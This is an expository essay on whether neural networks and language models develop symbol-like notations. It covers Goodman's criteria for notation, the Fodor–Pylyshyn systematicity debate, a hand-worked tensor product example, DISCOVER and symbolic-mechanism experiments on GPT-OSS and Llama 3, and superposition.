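# Symbolic notations and learned representations in advanced AI

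## Symbols, notations and vectors

Logic, mathematics and computer programming use symbols, which are distinct marks combined and rearranged according to fixed rules. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, compute with long lists of numbers instead. The same content can take either form. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows one sentence both as a tree with words at the ends of its branches and as a list of some fifty decimals with no recognizable words. Engineers did not choose those decimals, because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Researchers therefore have to investigate whether such lists contain anything like symbols, and whether AI systems develop their own notations.

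### Deriving by shape alone

A symbolic formalism is a system of discrete symbols with rules for combining them and for deriving some combinations from others. A fragment of logic is enough to show one. Capital letters stand for statements and the arrow stands for "if … then". The combining rule allows P → Q and excludes P → → Q. The deriving rule, which logicians call modus ponens, permits anyone who has both X and X → Y to write down Y. Three given lines then yield two new ones:

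1. P → Q (given)
2. Q → R (given)
3. P (given)
4. Q (from lines 1 and 3)
5. R (from lines 2 and 4)

A person can write lines 4 and 5 without knowing what the letters mean. The same five lines hold whether P, Q and R stand for "n is divisible by 4", "n is even" and "n² is even", or for rain, wet roads and long braking distances. *Notationality and the Information Processing Mind* (Goel, 1991) explains that this is useful because the purely formal rules guarantee that, under any interpretation that makes the starting lines true, whatever follows from them is also true. A machine that responds only to the shapes of marks can therefore reason correctly about what the marks stand for.

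McCoy and colleagues trace symbolic systems back to Pāṇini's grammar of about 500 BCE and Aristotle's logic of about 350 BCE. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, claimed that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) contrast that view with today's language models, which represent information as vectors and whose design includes no explicit incentive to form symbols internally.

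### From tokens to vectors and back

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, to improve the outputs. The list of numbers at any point in the network's computation is called an activation vector. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, an activation vector of several thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

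A large language model applies this machinery to text, which it first cuts into tokens, that is, words or parts of words. One common tokenizer, in Keller and Eisenmann's example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The identifiers are only labels, like the numbers on cloakroom tickets. A table then supplies a vector for each token. From there on a transformer, the design behind modern language models, keeps one vector h for each token position and changes it layer by layer. Leaving out some rescaling, the two steps in each layer are:

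- h ← h + attention(h, the vectors at earlier positions)
- h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector h at each position separately. Both steps add to h instead of replacing it, so later layers can use what earlier layers put there. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists hidden state, activation vector and residual stream as names for h.

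A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations, often as a direction in the space of vectors. The further the activation vector h lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is represented. In a toy example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3], the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], and the vector for *dogs jump* is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Plain addition loses word order, so *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* would have the same vector. Tensor product representations, which pair each element with its position before adding, are one proposed remedy. Features are also less firmly established than layers or neurons, which can be identified directly in the program. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses, and warns that a single number in the vector may contribute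 to several features.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) shows how attention and MLP layers work together on the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries a *Michael* feature to the position of "Jordan". There the MLP layers combine the two names into a feature for the person and add an associated feature, *plays basketball*, which the weights store. Attention then moves that information to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball".

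The prediction is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model draws one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. It produces a chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer, in the same way. Developers train "reasoning" models to produce a chain of thought before they respond, and Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves performance on tasks involving logic and relations.

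### Three places to look for a machine's language

The phrase "a language of machines" may refer to a model's internal activations, the text it writes for itself, or the messages it sends to other machines. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model may write flawless English while its activations encode properties that English has no word for, and two agents may exchange unreadable strings even though each reasons in plain sentences.

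The internal traffic is by far the heaviest. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links that feed information from earlier positions into the prediction at token 101 (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 prior positions). Each link carries 128 numbers, and any grammar governing this traffic is a product of training.

A chain of thought consists of tokens, so anyone with access can print it and try to read it. It starts out close to ordinary language because the model learned from human writing. But the model also stores activation vectors from earlier positions and uses them at later ones. Beckmann and Butlin argue that these vectors carry far richer connections than the transcript could preserve. They are right about the amount of information involved at each step. However, the vectors are not a separate hidden record, because anyone who has the weights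 and the complete text can recompute them, apart from rounding errors.

Messages between machines are the most varied of the three. They may be English, program code, signals that agents have settled on through use, or raw vectors, which some writers call neuralese.

Calling any of this a language also requires care. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) argues that language-like representations must at least have parts that act as subjects and predicates, which combine into simple sentences, which in turn combine into complex ones. Piccinini concludes that some representations in the human brain have this structure, although the brain encodes them nondigitally. If he is right, sentence-like structure does not require discrete symbols, and finding it in a network would not show that the network contains a notation.

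### What makes a notation

In everyday use a notation is a system of written symbols that combine by rules to express meanings in some special field. Gnoli gives mathematical formulas, chemical formulas and musical scores as examples. Put generally, a notation is a set of written marks, with rules for telling them apart and for what each stands for. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this exact in *Languages of Art* (1968). He wanted to know what a score must be like if it is to determine which performances belong to a work, and if each of those performances is to determine the score in turn. He separated marks, which are single inscriptions, from characters, which are classes of marks that count as copies of one another, such as all the written instances of the letter *a*. A notation in his sense meets five conditions:

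1. Characters do not overlap: no mark belongs to more than one.
2. Characters can be told apart: for any two characters, and any mark that does not belong to both, it is possible in principle to determine that the mark does not belong to one of them.
3. Meanings are unambiguous: every mark of a character stands for the same thing or class of things in every context.
4. Meanings do not overlap: no two characters stand for anything in common.
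5. Meanings can be told apart: for any two characters with different meanings, and any object that does not fall under both, it is possible in principle to determine that the object does not fall under one of them.

Conditions 1 and 2 concern only the marks, and a set of characters that meets them is a notational scheme. A notational system meets all five conditions. Goel retells a case that meets condition 1 but not condition 2. Suppose that the marks are straight lines and that any difference in length, however small, makes a different character. No line belongs to two characters, so condition 1 holds. But every measurement has some error, and a line could belong to any of the infinitely many characters within that error, so condition 2 fails.

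Goodman also required a performance to comply with its score exactly. *Ontmusic14. Critique of Nelson Goodman's Perfection Requirement for song identity* quotes his argument that once a single wrong note is acceptable, a series of one-note errors leads from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to *Three Blind Mice*. Discrete characters prevent this kind of drift in copying, because a copyist can restore each slightly misshapen mark to its proper character before passing it on.

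| | 1. Characters do not overlap | 2. Characters can be told apart | 3. Meanings unambiguous | 4. Meanings do not overlap | 5. Meanings can be told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical score | yes | yes | yes | nearly | yes |
| Lean source code | yes | yes | once the context is fixed | no | not always |
| English | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Token sequence, read as text | yes | yes | no | no | no |
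| Activation vector, as exact numbers | yes | no | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |

The musical score does best, as expected, because Goodman built the theory around it, but it still needs allowances. Tempo words such as "allegro" belong to ordinary language, and C sharp and D flat name the same key on a piano. English has a suitable alphabet but fails the conditions on meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) gives the examples of "cape", which can mean a piece of land or a piece of clothing, and of "man" and "doctor", which apply to some of the same people. Vague words such as "tall" also break condition 5.

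Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs step by step, surprisingly fails conditions 4 and 5. Its symbols are completely distinct, but "2 + 2" and "4" stand for the same number, which violates condition 4. It fails condition 5 because it can define the class of programs that eventually halt, and no general procedure decides which programs belong to that class. Whether it meets condition 3 depends on how much context one allows. Goel discusses a variable that names a printer in one function and a plotter in another, and replies that the computer has access only to the variables of the function it is currently running, so the name has one referent at any moment. He also drops condition 4 for computers, since a program doesn't need to get from the thing back to its symbol. A system can therefore be a symbolic formalism without being a strict notation. Checking a derivation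 requires characters that the machine can tell apart and rules that apply to their shapes, but it doesn't require each thing to have only one name.

Token sequences easily meet the first two conditions because each token is a whole number from a fixed list. But they have every ambiguity of the text they spell, and pieces like "h" and "appiness" have no settled meaning.

The activation vector fails condition 2 if its entries are exact numbers and every difference between them may matter. In this way it resembles a thermometer without a scale, or a picture, in which "any difference may make a difference" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). We cannot tell whether the vector meets the last three conditions until we know which features it encodes.

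### When the computer rounds the numbers

Actual computers store numbers with finite precision. A common format uses 16 bits per number, which allows 65,536 patterns. The activation vector at one position in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 entries, so in this format it has 2^131,072 possible bit patterns. This set is finite, and hardware can always distinguish its members. Read literally, conditions 1 and 2 make these patterns characters, which might suggest that networks have always used a discrete notation.

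Goel's account of where bits come from shows why this does not follow. The voltage in a circuit varies continuously. Engineers get a 0 and a 1 from it by choosing two ranges that the circuit can distinguish, making every voltage within a range have the same effect, and leaving a gap between the ranges that the machine does not use. Many different voltages then count as copies of one character.

When a network computes with its stored numbers, neighbouring values act as slightly different amounts of the same thing. Changing the last bit of one entry shifts the next layer's sums only a little. Two kinds of chip running the same model often produce vectors that differ in the final digits, and engineers treat the difference as noise. If bit patterns were the model's characters, moving it from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers would replace its entire alphabet, yet the model behaves almost exactly as before.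 The patterns are characters for the arithmetic circuits, but not for whatever the network represents. Goel gives a parallel example from the solar system. One could divide each planet's orbit into quadrants, number them and call them states, but nothing in physics justifies the division.

Training could still produce coarser characters by dividing the space of activations into regions separated by unused gaps, with every vector in a region having the same effects. Those regions would count as characters whatever the number format. Only experiments can settle whether networks do this. Goel suggested in 1991 that researchers trying to interpret the hidden units of networks were in effect looking for an analysis of this kind. A language model's design does impose discreteness when the model produces a token. Many different final vectors can lead to the same token, and the text that continues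 from there includes the token but not the differences between those vectors.

This raises three questions. If both symbols and networks' learned representations can encode structure, how do they differ? Do advanced AI systems, which already compute in vectors, also need notations, and do they develop their own? How could people read what such systems represent, or learn the concepts those representations encode?

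## The argument that thought needs symbolic structure, and how vectors can carry it

Philosophers were comparing symbols with neural networks as accounts of human thought long before language models existed. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner symbolic language. On his account, when someone believes that dogs chase cats, their mind contains a representation with parts that stand for dogs, chasing and cats, combined in a definite way. Mental operations depend on that arrangement, much as modus ponens depends on the forms of P and P → Q. The inner language need not resemble English or any other spoken language.

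### The argument against networks

In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this proposal against connectionism, the view that the mind works like a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, grant that both camps believe in mental representations. What divides them, on this telling, is whether those representations have a syntax. The argument goes as follows:

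1. People can form and understand an unlimited number of thoughts with a finite brain (productivity).
2. People who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs (systematicity).
3. The best explanation of both facts is that thoughts are compositional, which means that the parts of a thought and the way they combine fix its meaning.
4. A network whose representations have no parts could have one of two related thoughts and lack the other, so it leaves systematicity unexplained.
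5. A network whose representations do have parts, and whose operations respond to their arrangement, is a symbol system built out of neurons.
6. Networks therefore either fail to explain thought or merely show how a brain implements its symbols.

One objection to the argument from productivity is that nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts. No reader can follow a sentence with thirty nested clauses, and Fodor has to blame limited memory to maintain that the underlying ability has no limit. The argument from systematicity does not depend on this claim about memory, because systematicity shows up in three-word sentences. Most of the later debate was about systematicity.

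A crude network shows why systematicity is a problem for connectionism. Suppose that one unit switches on for "dogs chase cats" and another for "cats chase dogs". Destroying one unit leaves the other intact, so this network could represent one thought and not the other. We don't meet people who can understand only one of these sentences. In a symbol system the two thoughts share all their parts, and the machinery that assembles one can assemble the other. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. Connectionism has to explain systematicity to be an adequate theory of the mind, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative theory.

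### Replies to the dilemma

Some connectionists denied that their networks lack parts. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to build structured representations in networks and concluded that structure could not be the principal point of disagreement. If they are right, the dispute depends on the charge that networks merely implement symbolic systems, which makes it important exactly how a network would store the parts.

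The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that a representation can have parts without containing them. Written symbols are concatenated, so "P & Q" contains a P and a Q. But a representation can also be compositional in a functional sense, if one reliable procedure builds it from its parts and another recovers them. For example, we can encode the pair (3, 1) as 2³ × 3¹ = 24 and the pair (1, 3) as 2¹ × 3³ = 54. The numeral 24 doesn't contain a 3, but factoring 24 recovers both numbers in the right order. If networks store structure this way, they have the parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but they don't store them as a classical symbol system does.

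Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in the same year that parts which are not present cannot cause anything. A machine with 24 in its memory has only 24 to work with, and the 3 and the 1 are in our description of it. This objection is serious, and experiments can address it. Also in 1990, the philosopher David Chalmers trained a network to turn the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive without unpacking the sentence. The operation depended on the sentence's structure, although no separate symbols for subject and object appeared.

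Fodor and McLaughlin also held that a good theory should make systematicity inevitable. For them, showing that a network can be systematic was not enough, because engineers can also build networks that are not. Symbol systems do not make it inevitable either. A programmer can write a grammar that accepts "dogs chase cats" and rejects "cats chase dogs" while still using only symbolic representations. The classical explanation therefore needs a further assumption about which combinations the grammar allows, and a network might get the equivalent from its training.

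Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that large networks now combine ideas, produce novelty and learn from a few examples well enough to undermine the historical case for symbols in the human mind. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Scale helped bring about this progress, and so did meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems that each end with a test on new cases. New architectures alone were not enough, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically.

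Language models match people imperfectly. A misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a model to give an unsafe answer, which is somewhat like the piecemeal behaviour that worried Fodor. Models also learn from trillions of words, while a person learns from an estimated 10 to 100 million. But people are not ideal symbol processors either. Like language models, they let what they know about the world distort their judgement of whether an argument is valid.

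Griffiths and colleagues resolve the dispute with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. Symbols describe the problem well, because the training data come from symbolic systems such as language, code and mathematics. The procedure might not use symbols. This position is reasonable, but systematic behaviour in networks weakens the case for symbols in people only if the networks have no symbolic structure themselves. If they succeed by building such structure internally, Fodor's inference from behaviour to symbols looks as strong as before. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for research into what happens inside the networks. Two of the five authors, Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, have worked on the studies that follow.

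### The binding problem

Researchers looking for parts inside a vector usually start from the linear representation hypothesis. The version that McCoy and colleagues discuss generalizes the toy sum for *dogs jump* by treating an activation vector as the sum Σ e(c) of the vectors for all the concepts c that are present. Several popular methods for interpreting networks rest on this assumption.

But such a sum loses word order. With [2.0, −0.3] for *dogs*, [1.0, 0.5] for *cats* and [0.2, 1.1] for *chase*, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to [3.2, 1.3], and no later layer could recover who is chasing whom from this vector. The same happens with 7 − 4 and 4 − 7, or with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the system has to bind each element to its position.

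If every pairing of word and position had its own vector, *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* would be separate concepts, and addition would give the two sentences different vectors. But 50,000 words in 20 positions would require a million vectors, and learning *cats-as-subject* would not help the network learn *cats-as-object*. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection would apply to such a network.

### A tensor product worked by hand

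In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a solution that needs fewer vectors, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers (the elements) in roles (their positions), and gives each filler and each role one vector. In the example above, 50,020 vectors would be enough. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranging the products in a grid. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

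Let *cats* be (1, 2) and *dogs* be (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The verb adds the same grid to both sentences, so we can leave it out.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| dogs ⊗ object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Sum: cats chase dogs** | **4, −2** | **3, 1** |
| dogs ⊗ subject | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| cats ⊗ object | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
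| **Sum: dogs chase cats** | **4, 2** | **3, −1** |

The two sentences now have different representations. Both have the same left-hand column, (4, 3), which is the sum of *cats* and *dogs*. Only the right-hand column encodes word order, and its sign changes between the two sentences.

Unbinding recovers a filler from the sum. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", multiply each row by the subject role, add up the products, and divide by the squared length of the role vector, which is 1² + 1² = 2:

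- Top row: (4 × 1 + (−2) × 1) / 2 = 1
- Bottom row: (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2

The result is (1, 2), or *cats*. The object role gives (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 and (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which is *dogs*. This method works because the two role vectors are at right angles. A slightly longer method is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With more roles than can be linearly independent, the answer is only approximate, but it can still be accurate enough to identify the filler.

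If we had chosen (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, the grid for "cats chase dogs" would have had *cats* as its left column and *dogs* as its right column, which is concatenation. The classical way of storing parts is therefore a special case of Smolensky's, and choosing other role vectors is enough to produce a vector with no visible parts. Van Gelder's distinction is real, but the two methods are closer than the 1990 debate made them seem.

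Networks have vectors, not grids, and the vectors have whatever length the engineers chose. McCoy and colleagues therefore use the formula

E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

in which f and r are the vectors of each filler and its role, the matrix W turns the summed grid into a vector of the right length, and b shifts the result by a fixed amount. W can stretch and rotate the space so thoroughly that the numbers look random to a person. Later layers can still extract the structure, because they multiply by matrices too.

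Once someone has chosen the roles, this formula is very restrictive. If the roles are first, second and third place, for instance, the vectors for lists of letters must satisfy E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z), and the corresponding equation for every other exchange of this kind. The design of an ordinary network does not require its vectors to satisfy these equations.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

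McCoy and colleagues, with Smolensky among them, tested whether networks learn such representations without anyone having built them in. Their method is called DISCOVER and has three steps:

1. Record the vectors that a trained network produces for a large number of inputs.
2. Choose a set of roles, and fit the formula to the recorded vectors by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the average squared difference is as small as possible.
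3. Put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own, and count how often the whole output is still correct.

The formula is a guess about roles as much as about vectors, so the researchers compared several. For lists of up to six letters they tried these:

| Role scheme | Roles in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first, second, third, fourth | 6 |
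| Right to left | fourth from last, third from last, second from last, last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | both of the above for each letter | 21 |
| Neighbours | the letters on either side | 729 |
| Bag of words | the same role for all | 1 |

They began by training ten copies of a recurrent network, an older design that reads one letter at a time, to reverse lists. With bidirectional roles, every copy still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. Left-to-right roles did badly, even though they specify the order of a list completely. This failure shows that the formula cannot fit just anything.

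The result held for three types of network: multi-layer perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers. The researchers also tested a transformer whose output stage could read only one vector, which therefore had to hold the entire list. Each network learned to copy, reverse or interleave letters. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy of 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of network and task, and above 99% in the others. They always beat the neighbour roles, which had far more adjustable numbers, so flexibility alone does not explain their success. The bag-of-words scheme also did reasonably well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, so networks apparently encode order mainly when the task requires it.

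Language models are harder to test because they have a vector for every token. McCoy and colleagues first looked at the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, because they expected information about the whole to collect there. They studied seven models with about 1.5 to 27 billion weights, from GPT-2-XL to Google's Gemma 3. For each model, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the model's own vectors or those from the formula. Bidirectional roles also worked well for lists and more complicated sentences. Grammatical roles did worse, so the full stop's vector seems to encode word order more than grammar.

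A decoder can show what the vectors contain, but not whether the language model uses it. The most demanding experiment therefore tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, without a decoder. It used six tasks from four domains: arithmetic, syllogisms, the execution of short Python programs, and three grammatical transformations of English sentences. The researchers kept the vectors for the fixed instructions and replaced those for every other token in the prompt, in all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then had to answer from the replacements.

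The best formula assumes that the vector at each token holds that token and all earlier ones from the variable part, each in a role specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" would hold *spy* in a role that means "subject noun, viewed from the object noun". GPT-OSS normally scores 76% on syllogisms, 94% on making sentences passive, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks. With the formula's vectors, its accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

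### Moving an adjective, and the test on unseen pairings

If the formula is right, researchers should be able to change one part of a representation without changing the rest. They would subtract the vector for a filler in its current role and add the vector for a different filler, or for the same filler in a new role. For example, if the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", subtracting the vector for *clever* as the subject's adjective and adding the vector for *clever* as the object's adjective should make the model respond as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

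Across 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, the model gave the intended new answer in 90.3% of cases on average. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 turned its answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98.0% of cases. Moving a whole relative clause, which can also require a verb to change from singular to plural, worked in 95.8%.

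These edits are the best available answer to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that absent parts cannot cause anything. In GPT-OSS, no single number stands for *clever*, and each edit slightly changes every number in the affected vectors. Yet removing that particular component and adding another has the same effect as moving the word would, so the parts have causes and effects even though they can't be located in individual numbers.

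McCoy and colleagues tested whether the edits depend on grammar or only on word order, using pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, an edit can move *popular* from the fifth word to the eighth. In the first, the adjective then modifies the object of the verb, and in the second it falls inside a phrase that modifies the object. If only word order mattered, each edit would work equally well on either sentence. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentence type they were made for. On the other type, most failed almost completely, though for some relative clauses they succeeded in 38% to 61% of cases. So grammar clearly matters, but word order probably has some influence too.

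A good fit also doesn't show that a network binds fillers to roles systematically, because the formula has enough capacity to store *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* as two unrelated items. To rule this out, the researchers withheld some pairings while fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it to many sentences containing *scientist*, but none with *scientist* as the subject, and then use it to predict the vector for a sentence in which *scientist* was the subject. The prediction can be accurate only if the network encodes the withheld pairing by the same rule as the others.

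The baseline is guessing. If a sentence has n unseen pairings, someone who knew the words but not their places would order them correctly once in n! attempts, or one in six for three words. The formula did much better than this for almost all the networks, except for transformers that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The researchers also built an artificial network that stored each pairing as an unrelated item. The formula fitted it well on familiar pairings but failed completely on new ones, which confirms that the test can distinguish the two kinds of storage.

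Success depended on an extra term in the fitting procedure that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In preliminary tests on three language models, accuracy on unseen pairings was zero without the term and between 86% and 90% with it. Without the term, the formula memorizes each pairing separately. However, the term cannot create a regularity that the network's vectors lack, as the artificial network shows.

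### Symbol-like operations in a language model

Fodor's theory requires both representations with parts and operations that respond to how those parts are arranged. DISCOVER does not reveal how networks produce or use their vectors. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3 70B for operations that respond to arrangement.

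They used a type of problem that psychologists had given to seven-month-old infants. Each prompt has two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and a third that lacks its last word. An ABA prompt might contain "lamp river lamp", "coin tree coin" and "door cloud", and the correct continuation is "door". Because the words are random, associations between them don't help. The model got 95% of the problems right.

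Attention in a transformer consists of many heads, small units that each select earlier positions and copy some information from them. Three groups of heads did most of the work:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the other two and mark it as an A or a B, largely regardless of which word it is.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the sequence of As and Bs in the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
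- In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

Programmers would recognize the last step as looking up the value of a variable.

The evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but the word is an A in the first and a B in the second. When Yang and colleagues copied the output of certain heads from one prompt into the other, the model's predictions shifted towards the answer that the other rule would give. They also switched heads off, starting with those that had the strongest effects when copied, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them before the probability fell to zero.

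The symbols are not perfectly abstract, however, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain traces of the particular word. In a true symbol system, a variable would carry no information about the word it stood for. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

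The pattern task is also very simple. Keller and Eisenmann describe a more natural case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers who traced the model's computation found that it got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. This is reasoning in steps, but it is weaker evidence of symbols than the pattern task, because two learned associations in a row would be enough to produce the answer. The pattern task rules out that explanation by using random words.

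To study where these mechanisms come from, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. They measured symbolic processing by adding the average difference between the vectors for ABA and ABB examples at the point where the two patterns diverge, then counting how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. This flip rate was near zero when training included only 200 different problems and reached 100% with 100,000. With 100 words, it was 5% for two patterns and 95% for ten.

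The networks with 100 words and two patterns solved ordinary test problems correctly despite their low flip rate, which eventually rose sharply with further training. In a related experiment, Li and Webb trained networks with each word appearing only as an A or only as a B, then swapped the two groups. Networks with a large vocabulary were unaffected, but those with a small vocabulary failed because they had learned which words go where instead of the rule.

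The architecture made much less difference. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that look useful for handling symbols, and flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain multi-layer perceptron without attention reached 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps. Like Llama 3, the small networks had symbol abstraction heads, but they applied the rule by rotating vectors instead of using induction and retrieval heads.

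These results partly support Fodor and McLaughlin. The design of a network does not guarantee systematicity, and a network may behave well on familiar problems without it. But systematicity appears under conditions that researchers can state in advance and vary, so it isn't just luck, and identifying those conditions is a valid way to explain it.

### What a close approximation proves

An equation that can stand in for a network's vectors captures what the network needs for the task, but it may also include structure the network lacks. For example, bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that tracked only positions from the left, even though half of each role would be unused. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that some tensor product representation fits, not that they have found the simplest one. People also had to supply the roles, and a short conventional program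 could solve every task. No one has fitted such an equation to ordinary conversation.

In the test on unseen pairings, the researchers withheld pairings from the equation, but the network may have been trained on them. The test therefore shows only that the network stores its pairings in a regular way. Systematicity in Fodor's sense is the stronger claim that anyone who can handle a word in one position can handle it in another. Networks often fail at this. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A network could have compositional representations for every combination in its training data but for no others.

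Eliminativists hold that symbols are at best a rough description of what networks do. Implementationalists, such as Fodor, hold that a network which succeeds at symbolic tasks must contain a symbol system. Smolensky, a limitivist, holds that networks approach a symbol system without quite becoming one. For the tasks studied here, the evidence counts against eliminativism, because editing the proposed parts has predictable effects on what the model does, but it is harder to decide between Fodor and Smolensky.

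McCoy and colleagues side with Smolensky, partly because the edits to GPT-OSS did not always work. This isn't very strong evidence, because errors in the fitted equation could explain the failures, in which case the network might still contain an exact symbol system. They put more weight on a strange result from the full stops. The decoder reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences correctly from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the equation's approximations of those vectors, even though it had never seen the approximations in training. They conclude that the model's vectors have a symbolic structure plus noise, and that the equation gives a version without the noise.

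This is plausible, but "noise" may be the wrong word. Fitting an equation to many sentences averages away anything that does not depend on which word is in which place. The lost information does not help reconstruct the sentence, but GPT-OSS may well use it to predict what comes next. The traces of particular words that Yang and colleagues found are better evidence for Smolensky, because they occur inside the mechanism that is supposed to be abstract.

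Li and Webb's results also count against the idea that networks would merely implement symbols. Two of their networks could give the same answers to ordinary problems, and a purely symbolic theory would describe both the same way. Predicting which one will fail when the words swap roles requires knowledge of the vectors and the training data. On balance the evidence favours Smolensky, although it also supports Fodor's expectation that networks good at such tasks would have structured representations.

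A symbol system has one character for *cats* and another for *dogs*, with nothing in between, but in a tensor product representation a vector halfway between those for the two words is also a valid filler. Smolensky has developed theories in which a role holds a weighted blend of several fillers. DISCOVER gives each word one fixed filler vector in each layer it studies, so neither it nor the edits can show whether networks use the vectors in between.

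## Where learned representations do not behave like symbols

In written logic, each letter has its own space and comes from a fixed set, but activation vectors need not have either property. The edits to GPT-OSS treated each word as a single unit, which was enough for short sentences and sums. Experiments at a finer level, on how networks store features and quantities, have found a weaker resemblance to symbols.

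### More features than dimensions

A space of vectors with n entries has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another. Superposition means storing more than n features in that space, which causes some interference between them. The interference can be small because, when n is large, the space contains a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular.

We can see why by setting each of the n entries in two vectors to +1 or −1 with a coin toss. The cosine of the angle between them is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by n. It is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for identical ones. Each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the products mostly cancel, and the cosine is typically about 1/√n away from zero. With 4 entries that is 0.5, an angle of 60°. With 100 entries it is 0.1, or 84°, and with 8,192 entries, as in Llama 3 70B, it is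 0.011, or 89.4°.

If the entries of two vectors in 8,192 dimensions are each set to +1 or −1 by coin toss, a standard bound shows that the chance of their cosine falling outside ±0.1 is below 4 in 10¹⁸. A set of 700 million such vectors has about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so on average it contains less than one pair outside that range, and some sets must contain none. The space therefore has room for at least 700 million directions that are all within 6° of perpendicular to one another. But small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. With k active features in n dimensions, the interference on any one of them is typically about √(k/n) of a feature's own strength, so superposition works only when few features are active together.

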